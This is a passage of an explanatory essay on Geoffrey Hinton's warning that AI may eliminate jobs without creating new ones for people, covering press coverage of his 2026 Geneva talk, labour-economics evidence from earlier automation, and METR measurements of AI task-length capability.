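# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI may destroy jobs without creating new ones

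## What Hinton said in Geneva and the argument behind it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are the basis of today's AI. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has since become one of the best-known people predicting that it will cause mass unemployment.

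On 21 April 2026, Hinton presented that prediction at a conference at the United Nations in Geneva. He argues that AI may cause large-scale technological unemployment, the economists' term for joblessness that arises because machines replace workers faster than other work appears for them. People usually respond to such forecasts by pointing out that machines have destroyed jobs since the Industrial Revolution and other jobs have replaced them. Hinton's reason for concern is that an AI able to do the old jobs may also be able to do the new ones.

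### The talk

The UN Research Institute for Social Development and the World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental organisation, convened the one-day 2026 Digital World Conference at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva. The United Nations' event page, *2026 Digital World Conference (DWC)* (2026), gives the subtitle as "Digital Technology for Social Development", but the delegates seem to have talked mostly about AI. In *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, Okic reported for UN News that they discussed AI's role in social protection, labour markets, education and the move to green energy.

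The only detailed account of Hinton's remarks on jobs is a story by the news agency AFP, which ran in several outlets, including Digital Journal, as *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel*. During the day, participants had complained that debates about AI follow technical advances and commercial uses and neglect labour markets, inequality and public services. Hinton spoke at the end, by video link.

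In AFP's account, Hinton began with an exception to his claim about jobs. He said AI can raise productivity in fields like health care, where people always need more. He contrasted these fields with call centres, where he said AI can already do the work as well as people can and will soon do it better, and no amount of retraining will counter that. More broadly, if "we get super intelligent AI", he said, "any intellectual job it will be able to do", so even if new jobs are created, "AI will be a cheaper way to do ...".

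Superintelligence here means AI that is better than people at all, or nearly all, intellectual work. Hinton prefers the word to "artificial general intelligence", the more common name for the industry's goal. *Hinton Warns*, a DataFunTalk digest that mixes the Geneva talk with remarks from an award ceremony, reports that he called the more common term stupid because it treats intelligence as a single quantity, like temperature. An AI can be ahead of people in general knowledge but behind them in some kinds of reasoning. A superintelligence would be ahead in almost every area, and he believes one is approaching.

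No recording or transcript of the talk seems to be public, and the interpretation of Hinton's claim depends on a few words. AFP quotes him directly only on superintelligence and paraphrases what he said about health care, call centres and retraining. Even the direct quotation is two fragments that AFP's reporter joined with the words "meaning that". The natural reading is that AI will be the cheaper way to do new jobs *if* superintelligence arrives. Hinton may have meant the remark about cost more broadly, but this can't be checked without a full record of the talk.

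It is fairly clear from AFP's account that, in Geneva, Hinton accepted that new jobs might appear but doubted whether people would get them. He did not say there that AI will destroy jobs without creating new ones, though people often shorten his position to that claim.

Call centres are also the only threatened workplace that he names in AFP's report. Elsewhere he has used a wider range of examples, coding and legal work among them, but no account of the Geneva talk has him mentioning either, or the writing of essays. Those examples come from interviews. The legal one dates from June 2025, when Hinton told the podcast *Diary of a CEO* that call-centre workers and paralegals, the assistants who do research and drafting for lawyers, were currently most at risk, according to CP24's *‘Godfather of AI’ says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear* (2025). He put a number on the mechanism in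 the same interview. As the technology site OODA Loop reported it, "a person and an AI assistant" would do what ten people did before. (CP24 has him saying that for mundane intellectual labour AI "will replace everyone", OODA Loop that it "is just going to replace everybody". Both put the words in quotation marks, which is a fair warning about how exactly any of these reports can be read.)

Hinton discussed coding in an interview with CNN on 28 December 2025. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reported his reasoning: roughly every seven months AI becomes able to complete tasks twice as long as before, so within a few years it will handle software work that now takes a month, and projects will need very few people. The timeline fits the doubling rate. A working month is about 160 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks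 takes a little over seven doublings, or about four years. But the doubling rate doesn't show whether a firm that can hand month-long tasks to AI will need very few people.

Hinton's closest remark about essay writing is older and more general. At the Collision conference in Toronto in 2023, he spoke of chatbots "replacing people whose job involves producing text" and said that nothing like it had happened before, according to Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution*.

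### How the news reported it

AFP gave jobs only four of the nineteen short paragraphs in its report. It led with Hinton's call for strict regulation and his uncertainty about whether people can live alongside superintelligent AI. The headline came from his answer to people who describe unregulated AI as an accelerator and regulation as a brake. He said they want "a very fast car with no steering wheel". Tuoi Tre News, a Vietnamese outlet, ran the same text a day after the talk as *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026).

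Okic also opened with the car, but reported nothing Hinton said about work. She used him to introduce a busy week of UN meetings on AI, and cited a projection from the UN's trade and development body that the world market for AI will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. She mentioned labour markets once, in the list of the conference's themes.

Other sites then rewrote these two stories. The Indian site Asianet Newsable worked from material that matches AFP's and kept the part about jobs, but changed it in at least four places:

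- AFP had Hinton saying that AI does call-centre work as well as people and will soon do it better. In the rewrite it may do it better already.
- "Any intellectual job" became many intellectual roles.
- The condition, "if we get super intelligent AI", disappeared, and "in the future" took its place.
- Retraining moved. In AFP's text it cannot save call-centre workers; in the rewrite it cannot help people compete for new jobs.

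The result is stronger than AFP's version in some respects and weaker in others. Dropping the condition is the most serious change, because it turns a statement about what a superintelligence could do into an unconditional forecast.

UN News did not report Hinton's remarks on jobs, and four pieces based on its coverage also omitted them and distorted other details. Channel Africa's *AI pioneer urges “steering wheel” for AI as UN debates global rules* presented a tidied version of his joke about driving downhill without brakes as a direct quotation. *AI Godfather Warns Against Unregulated AI at UN Summit*, published by the consultancy Enterprise DNA, turned the talk into compliance advice for businesses. A blog post on Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology site, wrongly dated the talk 22 April. DataFunTalk put the $4.8 trillion figure in a headline beginning "Hinton Warns", although the figure was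 the UN's.

His older statements also reappear under newer dates. In August 2026, Fortune republished a story from the previous December with a new headline and updated phrases such as "last year". Hinton has also continued to make the case. That same month he shared a stage in Las Vegas with two other prominent AI researchers, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and The Current listed job displacement among the topics they debated. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge regarding AI* (Buntz, 2026) also identifies jobs as one of their main topics. By October, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had attacked Hinton's predictions and Hinton had answered him, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. So most people who have replied to Hinton about jobs were replying to something he said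 outside Geneva, and it matters which statement they were answering.

### Three claims that look alike

It makes a difference because Hinton's name is attached to three separate claims about new jobs:

- AI creates no new jobs.
- AI creates new jobs, but fewer than it destroys.
- New jobs appear, perhaps plenty of them, but AI does them.

Different evidence would count against each claim. A single new occupation with people working in it would disprove the claim that there will be no new jobs. Testing the claim that there will be too few requires counting both the jobs lost and the jobs created. If the worry is that AI will take the new jobs, a list of new job titles would prove very little without evidence of whether people or AI do the work, and at what price.

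It can also be hard to tell whether no new jobs are being created or AI is doing them. If a firm invents a new service and has AI run it from the first day, it hires no one to do that work, and employment statistics look the same as if the service had never been invented. The cause is different, though, because the economy is still producing new kinds of work, but people are too expensive to hire for it.

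Hinton has moved between all three over time. In Toronto in 2023, his doubt was about the number of jobs. Web Summit reported that he was not sure how anyone could "confidently predict" that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He was questioning other people's confidence, which leaves the outcome open.

In June 2025 he came closest to saying that there would be no new jobs. CP24 quoted him asking, if AI can do all mundane intellectual labour, "then what new jobs is it going to ..." But he immediately added that a person would have to be very skilled to have a job AI "couldn't just do". So his reason for expecting no new jobs was already that AI would do them, and he made an exception for the highly skilled. His condition was also milder than the one he set in Geneva, because mundane intellectual labour is a good deal less than all intellectual labour.

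On 31 October 2025, Hinton told Bloomberg Television that some economists point to earlier technologies that created jobs as well as destroying them, but that it was not clear to him that AI would do the same (paraphrased in Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). This is the weakest version of his claim, because he did not accept that the precedent applied to AI but made no forecast about new jobs.

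The claim that AI will create too few new jobs comes from Hinton's public conversation with the US senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025. Fore (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right about*, reported on 4 December that Hinton acknowledged AI will create new roles but did not expect them to come close in number to the ones it eliminates. Landymore (2025), in *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, covered the same conversation and wrote that Hinton thinks AI will be completely unlike past technological revolutions, which created new classes of jobs. Somebody who read only Landymore would conclude that Hinton expects no new jobs.

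Hinton then claimed in Geneva in April 2026 that AI will be the cheaper way to do whatever new jobs there are. This is the only one of these statements that AFP or anyone else reports as conditional on superintelligence. His forecasts about call centres, paralegals and programmers concern AI that exists or that he expects within a few years.

Hinton has probably never felt a need to choose between "what new jobs?" and "even if new jobs", although the sequence could look like a change of mind. The two views are compatible, since AI could create few new jobs and also do most of them. He was also answering different interviewers' questions, and several of the statements survive only in paraphrase.

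Hinton's certainty also varies. At Georgetown he compared prediction to driving in fog, where you can see clearly for 100 yards but see nothing at 200. "We can see clearly for a year or two," Fore quotes him as saying, "but 10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen." He included his own predictions in this. By that standard, his claim about call centres falls within the period he can predict. The confidence his Geneva claim about new jobs deserves depends on how soon superintelligence comes. If it is ten years away, by his own account he cannot predict what will happen then.

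### The argument in five premises

Distinguishing tasks from jobs helps to test the argument. A task is one activity, such as reading a scan or looking up a precedent. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person is paid to do. A paralegal looks up precedents, but also drafts letters, chases missing documents and calms clients. An AI that looks up precedents perfectly has taken over one of these tasks, but not yet the whole job.

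Displacement is the loss of human work when machines take over tasks that people did. Reinstatement is the gain in human work when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. New tasks lead to reinstatement only if people have that advantage, which Hinton disputes. When he said in Geneva that AI would be cheaper even at new jobs, he was in effect predicting displacement with no reinstatement to offset it.

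His statements add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Earlier machines left people other work to move into, mostly work of the mind.
2. AI can do work of the mind too.
3. When new jobs appear, AI will do those as well, and more cheaply than people.
4. Firms will choose whichever is cheaper.
5. Demand for what firms sell will often grow too little to make up for the workers that each sale no longer needs.

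If all five hold, people who lose their jobs will not find enough other work, and the result is technological unemployment.

Hinton stated the historical premise in a CNN interview in December 2025. eWeek's *A Stark Warning* quotes him as saying that the Industrial Revolution "made human strength more or less irrelevant" and that AI will do the same to intelligence. He gave the second premise in an essay for TIME, where he wrote that AI will likely replace most jobs that consist of mundane intellectual labour. The premise that new jobs will also go to AI is the claim he made in Geneva. On the premise that firms will take the cheaper option, Ma cites his remark to Bloomberg that the big AI companies are betting on massive job replacement. He stated the premise about demand on *Diary of a CEO* in June 2025. He called health care elastic, meaning that people use much more of it when it becomes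 cheaper to provide, with almost no limit, and said that most jobs are not like that. In Geneva he made a similar contrast between health care and call centres.

This list contains two arguments with different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the other. The first is about demand, and Hinton's call centres belong to it. It assumes an AI that is good but not superintelligent, so that one person with an assistant does the work of ten. People are still necessary, and how many of them keep their jobs depends mainly on how much more customers buy. The second is about superintelligence, and "any intellectual job" belongs to it. It assumes an AI that can do the entire job. Extra demand then doesn't help workers, because a firm with more orders buys more computing power and hires nobody. The outcome depends on whether AI takes the new jobs too.

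### If a premise fails

If one paralegal with an AI assistant can do the work of ten, which is Hinton's own ratio, the number of jobs left depends on demand. If clients buy the same amount of legal work as before, nine of the ten paralegals lose their jobs. If lower prices lead clients to buy three times as much, seven do. All ten keep their jobs only if demand rises tenfold. Where demand rises that far, the premise fails and AI eliminates no jobs in that field. Hinton accepts that this can happen. He expects health care to fare better than most industries, as Burleigh (2025) reported in June of that year, and he said much the same in Geneva. For his conclusion to hold, enough fields must lose jobs, like call centres, and few enough must keep them, like hospitals, but he has not estimated how many fall into each group. Even if a field shrinks, the economy as a whole may not lose jobs, because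 customers who pay less for one service have more to spend on others.

The premise that firms choose the cheaper option is very plausible, though it can fail for ordinary reasons. A law may require a human signature, customers may insist on a person, or the cost of reorganising an office around AI may cancel out the saving. These obstacles mostly slow the loss of jobs, giving workers and governments longer to adjust. Hinton also argues from the position of the companies that *sell* AI, which have to earn back enormous investments. That explains why they would like to replace workers, but it does not show that their customers will find it worthwhile. One piece of evidence about the buyers is a memo that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, sent to employees in June 2025. According to CP24, Jassy expected to cut the company's office workforce as it adopted AI, which supports Hinton, but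 he also wrote that it would need "more people doing other types of jobs", which does not.

If the premise about new jobs fails, displaced workers can find other work, and the Geneva claim fails too. The Georgetown claim could still hold, because there might be too few new jobs for everyone displaced. The argument is weakest where it moves from AI being able to do a job to AI being the cheaper way to do it. A superintelligence would by definition be able to do nearly any intellectual job, but whether it would be cheaper for every one depends on the price of computing power and what else the owners of that power could do with it. In AFP's report, Hinton asserts that it would be cheaper without giving a reason.

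One doubt about AI's ability to do intellectual work is that it may be able to do many tasks but not whole jobs. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario, raised this doubt when CP24 asked him about the podcast interview of June 2025. He agreed that all white-collar jobs carry some risk, but thought they would change dramatically rather than die out. Hinton has overestimated AI's effect on jobs before, when he forecast in 2016 that it would soon make radiologists unnecessary. If Daley is right, AI will displace some workers, but most will keep a job that looks different. Hinton would presumably answer that AI will before long be able to do the remaining tasks too. In TIME he rates AI systems well below Newton or Shakespeare in creativity but already level with an average person, and average people hold most of the jobs in question.

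The other doubt comes from Hinton's own views. He expects it to be a long time before AI is good at physical work, and he tells people who ask for career advice to train as plumbers. So even if AI could do all intellectual work, people could still have jobs in plumbing, carpentry, care and building. The likely problem would be low pay in those trades, because too many former office workers would be looking for jobs in them at once, but that isn't mass unemployment. The loss of office work would lead to general joblessness only if robots could also do the physical work or if there were a limit on how many plumbers and other manual workers the world could use, and Hinton's reported remarks in Geneva mention neither condition.

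Hinton's remaining premise is historical. He argues that machines took over physical work and people moved into mental work, but now machines are taking over mental work too. "You couldn't get a job just because you were strong anymore," he told CNN, as eWeek quotes him. Daley, who is much less alarmed, sees the same break with the past, and told CP24 that no earlier transition had "machines that think". The premise fails if earlier machines also took over a good deal of mental work and people found jobs anyway, or if employment recovered for some reason other than a move into mental work. Hinton could still be right about AI in that case, but he would no longer have an explanation for why the past is no guide, and two centuries in which the jobs came back would count as evidence against him.

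## How earlier technologies replaced the jobs they destroyed

Hinton's historical premise is that earlier machines left people other work to move into, mostly mental work. Hardly anyone disputes that other work appeared, since two centuries of machinery have not left most people in industrial countries without jobs. Three questions about that work matter for AI: why it appeared, how long people had to wait for it, and whether it was in fact mostly mental. If machinery automatically produces new jobs, Hinton needs a very good reason to expect AI to be an exception, but the record is much less comforting if those jobs depended on conditions that AI could remove.

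### What has to happen for jobs to come back

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo model how technology can both destroy and create work. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. A new technology changes which tasks are on the list, or whether people or machines do them, and this affects workers in three ways.

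Displacement lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. But a machine that takes over a task also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and have more money left for other things. Firms then hire people for the tasks machines don't do, in the same industry or elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, raises both the demand for workers and the labour share.

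Total pay is national income multiplied by the labour share. Suppose an economy earns 100 and workers get 60 percent, so total pay is 60. If automation cuts the labour share to 54 percent, income has to grow by 11 percent to bring total pay back to 60. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced, and income grows by only 3 percent, total pay falls to about 56. But if new tasks also bring the labour share back to 60 percent, the same 3 percent growth raises total pay to about 62.

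One odd implication is that mediocre machines can hurt workers more than excellent ones. A machine that barely undercuts the worker it replaces causes the full displacement with hardly any gain in productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. (Excellent machines help only while there are other tasks for people to do, and Hinton thinks superintelligence would remove that condition.)

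Nothing in the model ensures that the gains match the losses. Displacement depends on what engineers manage to automate, the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the result is and how customers respond, and reinstatement depends on whether anyone comes up with new work for people. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) adds that higher output per worker does not necessarily benefit workers, contrary to what many people assume, because firms hire according to what one more worker would add. A fully automated warehouse with three caretakers has very high output per worker, but its owner has no reason to hire a fourth.

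Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the balance between displacement and reinstatement in the United States from industry data. They could not observe tasks directly, so they counted a fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, after allowing for changes in prices. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two nearly cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year while reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent. Over those thirty years, the difference reduced the demand for labour by about 10 percent. Productivity growth also slowed, from 2.4 percent a year to about 1.5 percent, so it did less to offset the loss.

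These estimates are indirect. The labour share can fall for other reasons, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices, and the effects of automation and new tasks partly cancel out in the data when both occur in the same industry at the same time. "Demand for labour" here means total pay, not the number of jobs. US unemployment was a little over 4 percent in 2017, so the weaker balance had led mainly to slow pay growth rather than mass unemployment.

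Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that an economic law guarantees lost work will be replaced. Reinstatement kept pace with the loss of work for forty years and then fell behind, well before today's AI. But the figures don't show that Hinton is right, because reinstatement had weakened without stopping. His Geneva claim implies that it will stop, and the model allows for that.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

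In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for more direct evidence of reinstatement in American job titles. People describe their work in their own words on the US census, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When clerks repeatedly find a title that matches nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and identified the titles that had been added.

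Much of the work was removing false positives. For example, "software applications developer" did not count as new because "software developer" was already listed. The titles counted as new include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and wind turbine technician (2010). The index tends to list jobs some time after people start doing them. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910, four decades before the index listed airplane designers.

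Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 percent of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles added to the Census Bureau's index of occupations since 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. The overall estimate is probably the most striking figure supporting the view that technology replaces the jobs it destroys, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

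The main problem with the share of workers in new job titles is that it doesn't measure net job creation. Suppose one town had 100 workers in 1940 and 100 in 2018, of whom 60 have new titles, while in another town employment fell from 100 to 50, and 30 of the 50 have new titles. Both score 60 percent, though the second town lost half its jobs. The index doesn't show this loss, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles. We know from employment statistics, not from the count of titles, that the United States gained a great many jobs over the period.

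The headcounts are also estimates. The bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if 40 percent of the titles within an occupation are new, 40 percent of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally. The true figure may therefore be lower than 60 percent. A new title also does not necessarily mean a new activity. Sommelier entered the index in 2010, but restaurants had long employed people to look after the wine.

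Estimates for single decades are even less reliable. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used the same data to calculate that titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who pioneered the method, had put the shares at 8.2 and 4.4 percent. The share of new work therefore tripled between the two decades by Esposito and Zhang's estimates but nearly halved by Lin's. Because of this disagreement, job titles can't firmly establish whether the creation of new work was slowing before AI.

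The more useful finding, I'd argue, concerns where new titles come from.

Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They call a patent augmentation if it resembles what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which gave nail technicians something more to sell. They call it automation if it resembles the tasks that workers do, such as a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically. New job titles appeared in occupations with a lot of augmentation. Automation produced no additional job titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. To check that innovation was the cause, they traced both kinds of patent back to breakthroughs two decades earlier and got the same result.

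New work came from other inventions, and from people having more money or different needs, all of which happened to coincide with automation. This counts against the reassuring view that automation itself creates replacements for the jobs it destroys. Some of the new work was at new companies. Esposito and Zhang calculate that by 1998, firms started in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of US payroll jobs.

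The data also have a gap that bears directly on Hinton's Geneva claim. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they cannot measure those tasks because a census lists only the work people do.

### What happened to the hand weavers

National averages over eighty years don't show how long displaced workers may have to wait for a recovery. The British cotton industry had one quick recovery and one very slow one, a generation apart.

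Spinning was mechanized before weaving. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795, according to figures collected by Acemoglu and Johnson. Home spinners lost their trade, but cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. Between 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. This was a strong example of the productivity effect, and it probably shaped the early views of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, who told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers.

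Then factories began to install power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for hand weavers in the cotton industry (240 old pence made one pound):

| Year | Hand weavers | Weekly pay, in old pence | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Hardly any |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | About 240,000 | 75 | At least 100,000 by 1833 |

The number of hand weavers rose while their pay collapsed. In 1806 they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820 they earned less. Weavers told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825.

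Some weavers kept working at home because they hated factory discipline, but most had few other jobs open to them. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820 and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

The power loom can't fully explain the fall in hand weavers' pay. Piece rates were already falling after 1800, and in 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 hand weavers. So many people had crowded into an easy trade during the good years that pay would probably have dropped somewhat anyway, but the machines then kept it from recovering.

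Wages and living standards eventually recovered, but mostly for people other than the workers who had been displaced. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the British economy hardly rose until the 1830s, though another widely used price index puts the turn much earlier. Cotton factory workers got little increase in real pay between about 1820 and 1850. Brown (1990) counted hand weavers and factory workers together, allowed for the high rents and bad sanitation of the mill towns, and found that living standards in the industry improved only during the 1840s, when a weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been about 60.

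Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks finally raised the demand for labour. Railways from the 1830s, and heavier industry after about 1850, needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit trade unions and wider voting rights, without which employers could have kept more of the gains.

The case supports Hinton only indirectly. Britain had no mass unemployment in these decades, and employment grew in many industries. Workers were harmed by terrible pay in a crowded trade, which is closer to what might happen if too many office workers retrained as plumbers than to a world without jobs. But the case also shows that a country can replace the jobs it loses while almost none of the people who lost them get the new ones.

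Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1821 he added a chapter on it to his main book, and he wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour "if machinery could do all the work that labor now does". Hinton's argument about superintelligence is nearly the same and depends on the same condition.

### From muscle to mind

Hinton's reason for not relying on this history is the analogy between strength and intelligence that eWeek quoted. The analogy implies that people moved from physical to mental work and that mental work was largely safe from machines until now, both of which researchers can check.

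*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest test. The four economists, three of them at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, used US patents going back to 1850 as their record of new technology. They had a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, describe the tasks of every census occupation in each decade. Then they measured how closely the wording of each task matched the patents of the time. The closer the match, the more exposed the task was to new technology, and an occupation's exposure is the average across its tasks. Exposure measures only what technology could do, so they compared it with what happened to employment over the following decade.

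*Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that an occupation's employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade for each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the gap between a typical occupation and a clearly more exposed one. The effect also depended on how the exposure was spread across an occupation's tasks. Automatic switching took over nearly everything telephone operators did, and the job shrank rapidly. If technology takes over only a few tasks, workers can spend more time on the others, and such occupations grew faster than others with the same average exposure.

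The first half of Hinton's history holds up well. Machines took over manual tasks throughout the period, and from 1910 to 2020 employment grew about 3.1 percentage points a year faster in the most educated occupations than in the least educated. Technology explains only about 35 percent of that gap, so machines were not the only reason people moved from manual to mental work. Longer schooling must also have contributed.

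The evidence does not support the second half. Before the 1960s, technology related to mental tasks was associated with higher employment in the occupations that involved them, presumably because it made clerks and engineers more useful. After the 1960s, it was associated with lower employment. The share of patents related to mental tasks rose from about 8 percent in 1850 to about 36 percent in 2010, as computers spread. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the four economists, calls the result "a 50-year trend in the making" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026). Machines had therefore been replacing some kinds of mental work for about half a century before chatbots arrived, while total employment kept growing.

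Some of the people who lost mid-level office and factory jobs, or who would once have taken them, moved into more skilled mental work, and others went into low-paid services. Autor and colleagues find the same split in job titles created since 1980. The new jobs for people with degrees were professional, while those for people without were mostly in personal and health services. Liu and colleagues find that tasks that involve dealing with other people had little exposure to technology in any period. Workers could therefore turn to caring for, serving or persuading people as well as to mental work, but Hinton's analogy leaves out these jobs.

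The analogy between AI and machines that replaced human strength isn't quite right, because machines took over lifting and hauling but people still get paid to use their hands. About 60 percent of patents in 2010 still related to manual tasks, and inventors would have had little reason to work on those tasks if firms had stopped paying people to do them. Machines made raw power nearly worthless, and raw power was what horses offered when the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to them. Strength was only one part of physical work, and the rest survived. The same could be true of intelligence, since computers have already taken over calculating and filing without taking over the rest of office work. However, this argument applies only to AI that is good at some mental tasks and poor at others, and superintelligence would by definition be poor at few of them.

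Liu and colleagues do agree with Hinton about the direction of change. In their simulation of the next five to ten years, AI reverses the twentieth-century trend by shifting demand towards jobs that need less education and pay less. Middle-skill occupations gain between 0.29 and 0.85 percentage points a year relative to various kinds of white-collar work. But this result follows largely from the assumption that AI mainly takes over mental tasks that need less than five years of training. The simulation also forecasts shares of employment, and office work could shrink as a share of all jobs whether the total rises or falls, so it can't show whether displaced office workers will find other work.

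### The forecasts that failed

The most common reply to Hinton is that people have predicted for centuries that machines would end work and have been wrong every time, so he is probably wrong too. This argument relies on the track record rather than on an explanation of how technology creates jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, gives three examples. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. The economist John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do".

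The argument that machines are taking jobs and joblessness must therefore follow has failed repeatedly, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who makes it. But the past examples look weaker once you check what each person actually predicted.

In a passage quoted by Liu and colleagues, Keynes worried that labour-saving was "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". In the same essay he called this a temporary phase of maladjustment, and expected his grandchildren's generation to be rich enough to work only about fifteen hours a week. He was wrong about the hours, but he did not predict permanent mass unemployment, so its failure to arrive hardly refutes him.

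Simon's sentence is about what machines would be able to do, not about jobs. By 1985 they could not do anything close to all human work. His error is a reason to be cautious about timetables, including Hinton's expectation that superintelligence is approaching. But it isn't evidence about what would have happened to employment if Simon had been right, because machines have never been able to do all human work.

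Hinton's analogy implies an answer to the track record. Displaced workers found jobs because there was always valuable work that machines could not do cheaply. If AI automates that work too, past recoveries are not evidence that there will be another. The logic is sound, and both Ricardo's letter and Acemoglu and Restrepo's model are consistent with it.

Hinton's argument is less convincing as a description of AI so far, because machines had already automated much of the work that was supposed to be a refuge, and people found other work. A better version of his argument depends on timing. The telephone created work for operators, who did it for decades before automatic switching replaced them. In such cases, people did the new task before engineers worked out how to mechanise it. The delay gave workers time to earn a living from the new task, and gave the next one time to appear. An AI that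 could learn a new task as quickly as a person, and do it for less, would remove that delay. No earlier machine has done so across the whole range of human work.

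## Whether AI that can do the tasks can also do the job

Hinton's second premise is that AI can do mental work. This is already largely true of individual tasks, and AI can do more of them every few months. But employers hire people to do whole jobs, and Hinton's best-known forecast about a job was wrong. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hospitals now can't find enough of them, even though AI can read many kinds of scan as well as a doctor. Whether programmers and paralegals will also keep their jobs depends on why radiologists kept theirs.

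### Programming

AI has gone furthest in programming. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method. Researchers time skilled people on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success.

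A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, so someone still has to check which ones it got right. It doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

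Hinton's forecast about month-long software tasks was too cautious by METR's measure. It assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would double every seven months. Going from 27 hours to a 160-hour working month takes fewer than three doublings, or about nine months at METR's current rate.

The measure has some known weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but today's horizons are well past that range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling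 time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62. Because horizons are growing so fast, an error that large would shift the date when AI can do month-long tasks by only about four months.

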